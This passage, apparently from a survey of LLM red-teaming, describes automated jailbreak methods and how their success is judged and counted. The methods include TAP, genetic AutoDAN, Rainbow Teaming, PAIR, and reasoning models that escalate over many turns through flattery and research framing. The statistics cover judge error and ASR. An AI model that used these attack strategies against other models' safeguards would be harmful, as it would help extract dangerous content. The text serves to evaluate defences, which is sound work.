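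TAP's success also varies widely between model families. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven attacks on 510 HarmBench requests in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*. DeepSeek's models partly resisted TAP-T, a variant that reuses prompts found on another model, but were more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo to handwritten attacks. A developer testing only with TAP-T would have missed that weakness.

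### Keeping a population of prompts

TAP keeps several prompts at once but discards the tree once one succeeds. Two other methods try to improve the whole collection of prompts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) published one of them, AutoDAN, which has little in common with the left-to-right token search of the same name by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier. Liu and colleagues' method uses a genetic algorithm, a search modelled loosely on natural selection. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak, which a language model rewrites into a population of variants. In each generation, the search scores every variant by the loss on an agreeable opening, keeps the best, makes new ones by exchanging sentences and passages between good variants, and has a language model reword some of the results.

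This AutoDAN gets its feedback from the target's probabilities, so it cannot attack a chatbot that returns only text. In its original experiments on AdvBench, it succeeded on nearly all requests for Vicuna-7B and about 60% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, judged by keyword matching. The paper reports running time per request instead of queries per success. Every variant descends from a handwritten prompt, so the search mostly explores prompts similar to it. Maple and colleagues point out that its results also depend on the size of the population, the number of generations and how it changes prompts.

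*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps a varied archive of prompts in a grid, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds one prompt. At every step, the method takes a prompt from the archive, picks a cell, and has a language model rewrite the prompt to suit that cell's harm and style. It discards rewrites that are too similar to the original. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The method keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer in that cell.

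A prompt therefore competes only with others that target the same type of harm in the same style. A highly effective role-play attack can replace the prompts in the role-play cells, but not a weaker attack in a different style. With ten types of harm and ten styles, a run ends with up to 100 prompts, each with a different combination of harm and style, to the extent that the attacker and the labels distinguish these categories.

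*Rainbow Teaming* reports success rates above 90% on all the models it tested, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. These rates aren't directly comparable with AdvBench results, because the method writes its own requests and the rate is calculated only over the prompts kept in its archive. Queries per success is also a poor measure for this method, since a run keeps improving the prompts in the archive after its first success.

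### When one trick is enough for a high score

An attack loop that stops at its first success doesn't search for a second way to break the model. Tava's results showed that trained attackers used a narrower range of attacks as they improved, and untrained attackers can have a narrow range from the start. With PAIR's full budget, role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 requests on which it broke Vicuna, so the other two sets of instructions added at most six. The 88% success rate alone shows a developer only that Vicuna is weak. The breakdown shows that it is weak to role-play in particular, but not how well it would resist attacks once training had fixed that weakness.

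Xu and colleagues grade attacks by how many prompt variants each can produce for one request, which measures differences in wording more than in strategy. They rate GCG low, with fewer than ten variants, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN medium, and PAIR and TAP high, with more than 100 variants.

Maple and colleagues offer a measure based on which requests each version of an attack breaks. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of versions tested, $S(v)$ the requests on which version $v$ succeeded and $\mathcal{P}$ all the requests, then union coverage is

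$$\text{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}S(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}.$$

If two versions each succeed on 50 of 100 requests, their union coverage is 50% if they succeed on the same requests and 100% if they have none in common. In the single-stream experiment on Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded on 53% of requests with role-play, 55% with logical appeal and 69% with authority, and the three together covered 88%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best set of instructions succeeded on 75% of requests, and the three together covered 93%.

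Maple and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the three approaches succeed on different requests. But using three versions also triples the number of attempts, and running the authority instructions two more times would have raised coverage too. The 30-stream results fit this explanation, because role-play alone covered almost everything with that many streams. If the three sets of instructions had succeeded independently on Mistral, they would have covered about 93%, so their successes overlapped somewhat. Running each version alone for as many attempts as the three combined would separate the effect of variety from that of extra attempts.

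The two studies also disagree about which approach works best. Maple and colleagues found that authority was the strongest, while Chao and colleagues, who used different attacker and target models, found that it was usually the weakest. The best approach for one pair of attacker and target models is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

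The early experiments used attackers such as Vicuna-13B, partly because more capable models tended to refuse the task. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 22 open models to stop them from refusing, then tested them as attackers on 29 targets. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on the first 50 HarmBench requests, across more than 600 attacker-target pairings. For each pairing they used the result of the most successful attack, with up to 25 attempts per request.

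They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues combined the two in a capability gap. For an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$, both between 0 and 1,

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. They then fitted a curve for each target, and the median curve is

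$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta-0.79)}}.$$

On the median curve, an attacker that scores 0.62, about as high as the best one in the study, succeeds about 68% of the time against a target that scores 0.40, 31% against one that also scores 0.62, and 9% against one that scores 0.80. A fixed attacker succeeds much less often as targets improve, while better attackers make old targets easier to break. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also predicted results on commercial reasoning models fairly well, although those models were more capable than every attacker in the study.

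Capability explains less about how well a model resists attacks. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left Llama 2 and Llama-3-8B out of the median curve. They suggest that these models had unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless questions. More capable models may resist attacks better partly because their developers also spent more on safety, and the study can't separate the effect of that spending from the effect of capability.

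They also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. This assumes that a person attacks like a language model with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. But people reuse tricks across requests and learn over months. The four attacks did neither, so the forecast applies better to automated attackers than to people.

A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, can attack with an even simpler setup. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four such models a single set of instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. Unlike in PAIR, the target received the whole conversation, so the attacker could start harmlessly and escalate. The attacker received the target's replies but no judge scores. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote their own 70 requests with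 help from Grok 3, after finding AdvBench too repetitive and partly nonsensical.

The overall success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced a response with the highest harm rating at any turn, so each request had up to 360 chances. The results for individual models are more useful. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3-235B on 13%. Across all four attackers, attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%, which is two requests.

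When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to the targets, no target received the highest rating on more than about 4% of them. The conversations clearly made a difference, though they also gave each target many more chances to fail.

Qwen3-235B's poor result is hard to explain by general capability. It often revealed its plan to the target or mistakenly began defending against the attack it was supposed to carry out. Conversely, specialised training can make small models effective attackers. A later update of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only one billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to break much larger models. Training also greatly improved the AdvGRPO attacker without increasing its size. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve could miss such gains,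 since they would barely change scores on a test of general knowledge.

Strong attackers were not especially inventive, since their strategies largely matched those listed in their instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues found flattery or rapport-building in about 85% of attacker messages and an educational or research framing in 69%.

### When the search and the score share a judge

In Mehrotra and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 scored the responses during the search, determined when to stop, and provided the final success rate. In the newer PAIR experiments, Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, both stopped the search and scored the result. When the same judge does both, every search it stops as a success is also reported as one, even if the judge was wrong.

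Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ failed responses is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With a hypothetical error rate of 2% per response, the chance that the judge makes at least one error is 2% after one response and 70% after 60, if errors are independent. TAP also generates new prompts from those with the highest scores, so if the judge overrates a certain kind of evasive answer, the search will move towards prompts that produce it.

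In practice, a judge's errors are far from independent. PAIR sent Claude 2.1 up to 9,000 prompts over 100 requests with no successes, so Llama Guard evidently didn't label plain refusals as harmful answers. The main risk of false positives comes from borderline responses, such as a vague outline or a story with the harmful part missing, and a search that revises its prompt after each refusal tends to produce more of those.

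Mehrotra and colleagues relabelled responses by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and found that GPT-4 had labelled 13% of the failed responses as successful jailbreaks. TAP led PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo by 40 percentage points under GPT-4's labels but by only 18 under the human labels. More than half of TAP's measured advantage therefore depended on scoring the responses with the same judge that had guided the search.

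Another TAP experiment shows how far two judges can differ. Llama Guard screened each target's responses and replaced any it classified as unsafe with a refusal. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests for GPT-4 and 96% for GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4. Llama Guard had classified all of those successful responses as safe, so if it had also been the final judge, as in the newer PAIR experiments, the success rate would have been close to zero.

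Panfilov and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their final judge, the HarmBench classifier, out of the search and using it to score every response the target gave. Scoring only the last response can undercount successes. The search may stop because the judge guiding it wrongly marks a response as a success, when a few more attempts would have produced a real one, and the final judge then records a failure.

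They also ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge inside the loop. A better judge raised ASR@1 because it was better at picking the single most promising prompt, but ASR@25 hardly changed. The scores apparently gave the attackers little useful information beyond what was already in the target's replies. This may not hold for TAP, where scores determine which prompts are kept, but with PAIR, researchers can use a cheap judge to guide the search and a better one for the final count.

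## Deciding whether a response counts as a success

Papers on jailbreaks use "success" in at least three senses, and a judge that is accurate for one can be badly wrong for another. The loosest sense is non-refusal, where an attack succeeds if the target doesn't decline the request. Attempted compliance is stricter, because the target must also try to do what the request asks. Zou and colleagues chose this criterion for AdvBench's behaviors. The strictest is useful harm, where the response must contain something that would help a person carry out the request.

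The table applies these criteria to six invented responses to a request for a tutorial.

| Response | Non-refusal | Attempted compliance | Useful harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology and nothing else | No | No | No |
| The request itself, translated into English | Yes | No | No |
| Advice on how to avoid becoming a victim | Yes | No | No |
| An outline with headings but no details | Yes | Yes | No |
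| Detailed steps that rest on invented facts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detailed and accurate steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If an attack produced one response of each kind, its success rate would be 83% by non-refusal, 50% by attempted compliance and 17% by useful harm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the replies back into English. Across three target models and 50 AdvBench requests, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), but a judge that scored answers for being specific and convincing counted four (2.7%). The researchers read one Vicuna-7B reply per request and found that 31 of the 50 only repeated the request in English, probably because the model treated the prompt as a translation task.

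In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported on GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic. They ran into the same problem, as most of the full replies they got were vacuous or incoherent.

The right criterion depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether refusal training withstands an attack should probably count clumsy attempts to comply, because a more capable model with the same weakness could give a competent answer. Someone estimating how much an attack helps criminals needs to know whether the answers are useful. But getting a useful answer depends on the target model's ability as well as on whether it complies, so a low success rate may only mean that the model is weak. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models sometimes had lower success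 rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated attack instructions.

A jailbreak can also make the target model less capable. To test this, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers such requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in the quality of its answers should come from the jailbreak making it less capable. The jailbreaks that got the most non-refusals from three safety-trained models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless exam questions. Counting non-refusals as successes therefore gives the highest scores to jailbreaks that tend to make answers worse.

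### Keyword matching and trained classifiers

Keyword matching only checks that the response contains no listed refusal phrase. It takes almost no compute, and anyone with the same list gets the same labels. But the lists vary; for example, Paulus and colleagues added words to the list Zou and colleagues used.

Keyword matching makes errors in both directions. In one of Paulus and colleagues' examples, the target apologised that a language model can't develop apps but then outlined the harmful app anyway, and keyword matching counted this as a failed attack. Such misses can outnumber the false successes. For an attack that puts twenty harmful questions and answers before the request, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a 40% success rate on Vicuna-7B by keyword matching and 44% by the judge that scored the answers' quality. So although a keyword-matching rate is usually too high, it isn't a reliable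 upper limit.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, takes a description of the harmful behavior and the response as input and outputs yes or no. Researchers can run it on their own hardware, so its labels don't change when a company updates a commercial model. It is likely to be less reliable on kinds of response that differ from its training examples.

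Nguyen and colleagues also used an older classifier, trained on pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred for helpfulness and harmlessness. For an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, it recorded no successes in 150 cases, while the judge that scored quality recorded 56. For the translation attack, it recorded 94 successes and that judge recorded four, so the classifier is neither consistently strict nor consistently lenient. Independent human labels would be needed to tell whether its zero for the fiction attack is an error or reflects a different standard for whether a harmful story counts.

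Content-moderation classifiers are a poor substitute because they detect harmful language, not whether the response answers the request. They can miss harmful instructions written in neutral language and flag insults that give no help. Souly and colleagues found that, of the older judges they tested, only OpenAI's moderation tool underestimated success on average.

### Verdicts, rubrics and sub-questions

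Most newer judges send the request and the response to a general-purpose language model, along with written instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares five such judges with HarmBench's classifier.

JailbreakBench's judge gives a single verdict on the whole response. This works for any type of request, but *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that such overall judgments are often inaccurate. A long, agreeable answer can look like a success even if the important part is missing.

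JailbreakRadar's judge breaks the verdict into three conditions. The response must add something beyond the prompt, stay relevant to the original request, and either give some of the requested information or express willingness to do so. The last condition makes it very lenient. When Huang and colleagues tested it on 330 responses, it recognised 72 of the 73 real successes but accepted 305 responses in total. (These counts follow from the percentages they report.)

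StrongREJECT's rubric asks the judge model for three ratings. It records whether the response refuses ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is. The score is

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A response that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625. If the judge model classifies the same response as a refusal, the score is zero, however detailed the response is. Subtracting 2 means that a response with the lowest rating on both scales also scores zero, so an incoherent answer scores the same as a refusal.

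To calculate an attack success rate from StrongREJECT scores, researchers have to choose a threshold for success. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, while *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.25. A response rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375, so it counts as a success only under the lower threshold. Readers therefore need to know a paper's threshold, as well as that it used StrongREJECT, to interpret its success rate.

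JADES has the judge model split the request into weighted sub-questions, find the sentences in the response relevant to each one, and score each partial answer. For example, if three sub-questions are weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a response that answers the first fully, the second halfway and the third not at all scores 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. JADES counts scores between 0.25 and 0.75 as partial successes, and uses 0.25 as the threshold for yes-or-no verdicts.

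Padding affects this score less than it affects an overall verdict, but the score depends heavily on how the judge model divides the request. If the model gives harmless background a weight of 0.3, a response that explains only the background can pass the success threshold.

JailMeter, the judge that Huang and colleagues developed, removes padding before it evaluates a response. It cuts the response into chunks and keeps those relevant to the request. It then uses two further prompts to score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and revises the selection until the combined score stops improving. The final verdict is based only on the remaining text, which must completely answer the original request to count as a success.

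### How well judges agree with people

To test their rubric, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate responses from four models to 60 requests under 17 jailbreaks. They rescaled the median rating for each of 1,361 responses to between 0 and 1 and compared it with the scores from automated judges. Bias is the average difference between a judge's scores and the human ratings, so positive and negative errors can cancel. Mean absolute error averages the sizes of those differences, regardless of direction.

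| Judge | Bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.484 | 0.580 |
| PAIR's scoring instructions | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 |

Keyword matching overstated success by almost half the scale. StrongREJECT and HarmBench were nearly right on average but still made errors on individual responses.

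The moderation tool's overall error, which looks no worse than that of PAIR's instructions, is misleading because only about a quarter of the responses contained anything harmful by the human ratings (a share calculated from the paper's error figures). A judge that rarely labels responses harmful is therefore right most of the time. On the harmful responses alone, the moderation tool's average error was 0.761.

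Souly and colleagues tested a rubric they had designed, on requests they had selected. Mu ran the six judges, none of which was their own, on two existing sets of responses with human labels. Five of the judges need a judge model, and Mu used the same one for all five, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and its refusals removed so that it wouldn't decline to read harmful text. For HarmBench, they used its own classifier.

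The first set, JailbreakQR, contains 400 responses, some of them plain refusals, from four target models under five attacks. Three people labelled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini. Huang and colleagues removed every response with a stock refusal phrase and counted the others as successes only if they were complete, clear and on-topic. A partial answer would therefore probably count as a success in the first set and a failure in the second.

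On JailbreakQR, JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses and wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures. StrongREJECT's accuracy was 89.5% and HarmBench's was 88.3%. The gap between those two is five responses out of 400, so I wouldn't choose one over the other on this evidence.

On JailMeter-Eva, JailbreakBench's judge had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of only 64.7%, meaning that 64.7% of the responses it labelled successes were real successes. Accuracy was higher because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would be 77.9% accurate. Huang and colleagues report this same accuracy for a judge built on Llama Guard, which identified none of the successes.

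Mu's percentages make it possible to work out how many responses each judge got wrong on this set:

| Judge | Real successes recognised, of 73 | Failures miscounted, of 257 | Precision | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 87.0% | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 81.3% | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 64.7% | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's judge labeled about 12% of the failures as successes. Because there were 3.5 times as many failures as successes, these 30 errors made up more than a third of the 85 responses it labeled successful. With the same error rates and equal numbers of successes and failures, about 87% of the responses it labeled successful would have been actual successes.

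The judge's measured success rate was only 3.6 percentage points above the true rate of 22.1%, because the 18 real successes it missed partly offset the failures it wrongly counted as successes. A judge can get the rate nearly right while mislabelling many of the responses, which is a problem for anyone who wants to collect working attacks and learn from them.

Each of the two sets came from a team that also developed one of the judges. The JADES team made JailbreakQR, and Huang and colleagues, who developed JailMeter, made JailMeter-Eva. Mu warns that a judge and its developers' labels may share assumptions about what counts as a success. Shared assumptions can't fully explain JADES's lead, since it also came first on JailMeter-Eva. JailMeter did not benefit in the same way. Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.3% for it on their own set, but Mu ranks it there below StrongREJECT,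 which scored 93.0%.

Both sets are small and entirely in English, and people don't always agree on the labels. Annotators' agreement on JailbreakQR was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mu also ran the judge model at a temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same response differently on a second run.

The choice of judge model can matter as much as the choice of rubric. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT on JailMeter-Eva with GPT-4o mini as the judge model, it detected only 25.7% of the real successes. With Mu's Qwen model, it detected 89%. The two papers may also have used different thresholds, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues rightly warn that the accuracy checks on the original StrongREJECT judge don't carry over to a different judge model.

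### Rescoring AdvPrompter

Paulus and colleagues rescored part of their results with StrongREJECT, using GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell gives the percentage from keyword matching, then the percentage from StrongREJECT. AutoDAN here is the left-to-right token search by Zhu and colleagues.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, ASR@10 | Vicuna-7B, ASR@1 | Mistral-7B, ASR@10 | Mistral-7B, ASR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
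| AdvPrompter | 87.5 → 72.8 | 33.4 → 22.7 | 96.1 → 85.5 | 54.3 → 35.1 |
| AutoDAN, universal suffix | 84.9 → 71.7 | 63.2 → 51.7 | 86.5 → 71.3 | 51.9 → 23.4 |
| GCG, universal suffix | 82.7 → 69.0 | 36.7 → 46.0 | 99.0 → 89.3 | 46.2 → 41.4 |

Paulus and colleagues conclude that StrongREJECT lowers success by 10 to 15% and leaves the order of the methods unchanged. This is accurate for ASR@10, where the drops range from 9.7 to 15.2 percentage points.

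It isn't accurate for ASR@1. On Mistral-7B, AutoDAN lost 28.5 points and GCG moved from last place to first, so changing the judge can change which attack looks best, even within one paper. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's figure went up. No response can score more than 1, so if both judges scored the same responses, then on at least 9% of the requests StrongREJECT must have given credit to answers that keyword matching had counted as failures.

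The StrongREJECT figures also differ from the usual success rates because they are average scores. Paulus and colleagues took the highest score among the attempts on each request and averaged these scores over the requests, without applying a threshold. A harmful answer in the form of a story or a joke scores about 0.5, so it counts as about half a success. If six of ten requests score 1, two score 0.5 and two score 0, the average is 70%, but the success rate is 80% with a threshold of 0.25 and 60% with a threshold just above 0.5. Some of the drop in the table may therefore come from responses that got partial credit rather than from complete failures.

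### Answers that are specific, convincing and wrong

A target model can answer a harmful request with detailed but made-up information. Mei and colleagues (2024) built the BabyBLUE benchmark to examine such content in apparent jailbreaks. They found that some kinds of fabricated response lead commonly used judges to record false successes.

StrongREJECT doesn't fully prevent made-up answers from counting as successes. Its rubric has a judge model rate whether an answer is convincing, and a model that lacks the relevant facts can give a fluent invention a high rating. Souly and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions that have checkable answers and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. The rubric loses this advantage on AdvBench, because Zou and colleagues didn't select its requests that way.

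Judges can look facts up instead. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* includes among its baselines a model that can search the web before giving its verdict and a version of JADES that checks claims in the response against Wikipedia. This should help with subjects such as textbook chemistry, but Wikipedia is unlikely to show whether a plan for a particular fraud would work.

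Accuracy is also the wrong test for some AdvBench requests, such as those for misinformation, where the attacker wants false content. A judge that rejected every response containing false claims would count the most effective answers to these requests as failures. The test should therefore depend on the request. For example, a judge could check whether a set of instructions would work, or whether readers would believe a fake news article.

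### Changes in style, attack and target

An attack often changes how the target writes. If it asks for a story, the answer may include dialogue, suspense and a lot of irrelevant text. A judge should ignore changes that don't affect how harmful the answer is, and some evidence suggests that language models have difficulty doing this.

Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10, then rate versions with a different tone or more words. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone lowered the average rating by 0.44 points with Llama 2-7B, 0.86 with Vicuna-7B and 1.95 with Qwen3-8B. Extra wording raised the ratings slightly with Llama 2 and Vicuna but lowered them with Qwen3. Two judge models can therefore react quite differently to the same change of style. The experiment doesn't measure errors in judging harm, because the models were rating general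 quality and a fearful tone might reasonably make an answer worse.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on the target model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that their rule-based and GPT-4 judges both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful content, but rarely made such errors with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence that models tend to favour their own output, which is a problem when the same model serves as target and judge.

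They suggest that attacks can differ in the same way. A suffix of nonsense characters may confuse the target and make a fabricated answer more likely, so such attacks would produce more false successes than readable ones. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Another group's study of sampling settings provides a clearer case. Their trained classifier labelled some responses as harmful that contained only markers for unknown text or the end of the text, and the researchers had to filter these out.

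Attackers could also target the judge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading text in a response might sway their judge's verdict. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends that papers include an adversarial test of the judge and report its precision and recall (the share of real successes it recognises) on a human-labelled sample.

### How judge errors change the attack success rate

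Chouldechova and colleagues calculate how much such errors can shift a result. Let $a$ be the true attack success rate under the chosen criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

Suppose the target gives one response to each of $n$ requests. On average, $an$ of these are real successes, and the judge accepts $\text{TPR}\times an$ of them. The other $(1-a)n$ are failures, and the judge accepts $\text{FPR}\times(1-a)n$ of those. Adding the two and dividing by $n$ gives the expected measured rate:

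$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

In their example, two target models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. On model A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. Out of 100 responses, it accepts 38 of the 50 real successes and 8 of the 50 failures, for a measured rate of 46%. On model B, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it accepts 45 successes and 15 failures, for a measured rate of 60%. The measured rates differ by 14 percentage points even though the models are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

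False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.058, about what JADES achieved on JailbreakQR, a true rate of 2% becomes a measured rate of 7.5%. A judge's FPR depends on what the failures look like, so it can change from one target to the next. The error would probably be smaller for a target that gives mostly plain refusals, since those are easy to recognise.

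If researchers know both error rates, they can turn the formula around and estimate the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This works only if the judge accepts real successes more often than failures, and the estimate becomes unstable when the two rates are close.

Gao recommends correcting the measured rate for the judge's precision. Multiplying the rate by the precision removes the false successes, but it doesn't add back the real ones that the judge missed. For JailbreakBench's judge on JailMeter-Eva, 25.8% × 0.647 gives 16.7%, below the true rate of 22.1%. Dividing by the TPR of 0.753 brings the estimate back to 22.1%. The precision has to come from the same set of results, because it falls when successes are rarer, even if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

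The safest way to estimate these numbers is to have people label a random sample of the study's own responses. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack, which takes a lot of labelling. If the judge wrongly accepted five of 100 responses that people labelled as failures, the FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If a target's measured success rate is 6% and the judge's TPR is 0.90, an FPR of 2% would put the true rate at about 4.5%. With an FPR of 6% or more, false positives could account for every recorded success.

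## From judged responses to a percentage

A judge labels one response at a time, but an attack success rate (ASR) usually counts requests. If an attack produces several responses per request, researchers have to combine the labels, and the rule they choose determines what the percentage measures. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while most papers report the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

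### Five rates from the same labels

Suppose an attacker tries each of three adversarial prompts, A, B and C, once on each of five requests. A scoring model then picks the most promising of the three responses to each request. The judge's labels below are invented.

| Request | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Scorer's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Success | Failure | B |
| 2 | Failure | Success | Failure | C |
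| 3 | Failure | Failure | Success | C |
| 4 | Failure | Failure | Failure | A |
| 5 | Failure | Success | Failure | A |

Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ on request $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, with $n$ requests and $k$ attempts on each. The scorer picks attempt $c(i)$ for request $i$. These 15 labels give five different rates.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with prompt A | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{i1}$ | 20% |
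| All responses | $\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}$ | 33% |
| Best of three, chosen by the scorer | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{i,c(i)}$ | 40% |
| Best single prompt | $\max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ij}$ | 60% |
| Any of the three (ASR@3) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}$ | 80% |

The one-attempt rate, or ASR@1, describes an attacker with a single try, while ASR@k describes one who can try $k$ times and recognise a success. If the attacker must choose one response without the judge's help, the scorer's rate is more realistic. It can't exceed ASR@k, and it is lower whenever the scorer picks a failed response when a successful one was available, as with requests 2 and 5.

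An ensemble combines several different prompts or attacks, and a request counts as a success if any of them works. The success rate uses the same formula as ASR@k. Zou and colleagues reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5 with an ensemble of four suffixes, and 47.4% with their best single short suffix.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for success by any attempt and another used it for the success rate of the best single prompt. In the example, these would be 80% and 60%. Luck also raises the best single prompt's score if researchers choose the prompt using the same requests they report results on. If ten prompts each had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the highest score among them on 50 requests would average about 61%.

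### How repetition raises the rate

If every attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then each attempt fails with probability $1-p$ and all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 60% after 90 and 98% after 392, even though the attack itself has not improved.

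The formula doesn't apply to adaptive attacks, which use the result of one attempt to write the next. PAIR's attacker model receives each refusal before it revises the prompt, so its chance of success may rise with this feedback, or fall if it keeps reusing an ineffective approach.

Requests also differ in difficulty. If request $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, the expected rate is

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

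Putting the average probability into the simpler formula overestimates the ASR, sometimes by a lot. For example, two hypothetical targets, A and B, both have a one-attempt ASR of 10%. On A, every request has a 10% chance of success at each attempt, while on B, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 attempts, the ASR is 99.5% on A and still 10% on B.

The ranking of attacks can change for the same reason. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using 159 HarmBench requests. ADV-LLM uses a trained model to write suffixes, while the other attack randomly changes letters and capitalisation. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR@1, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts they reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for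 ADV-LLM.

### Predicting success at larger numbers of attempts

Running 1,000 attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. Estimating each $p_i$ from, say, 100 attempts and putting it into the formula is unreliable for hard requests. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. Its estimated probability is then zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

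Feng and colleagues instead assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the counts of successes. For large $N$, the rate after $N$ attempts then follows from the rate measured after $n$:

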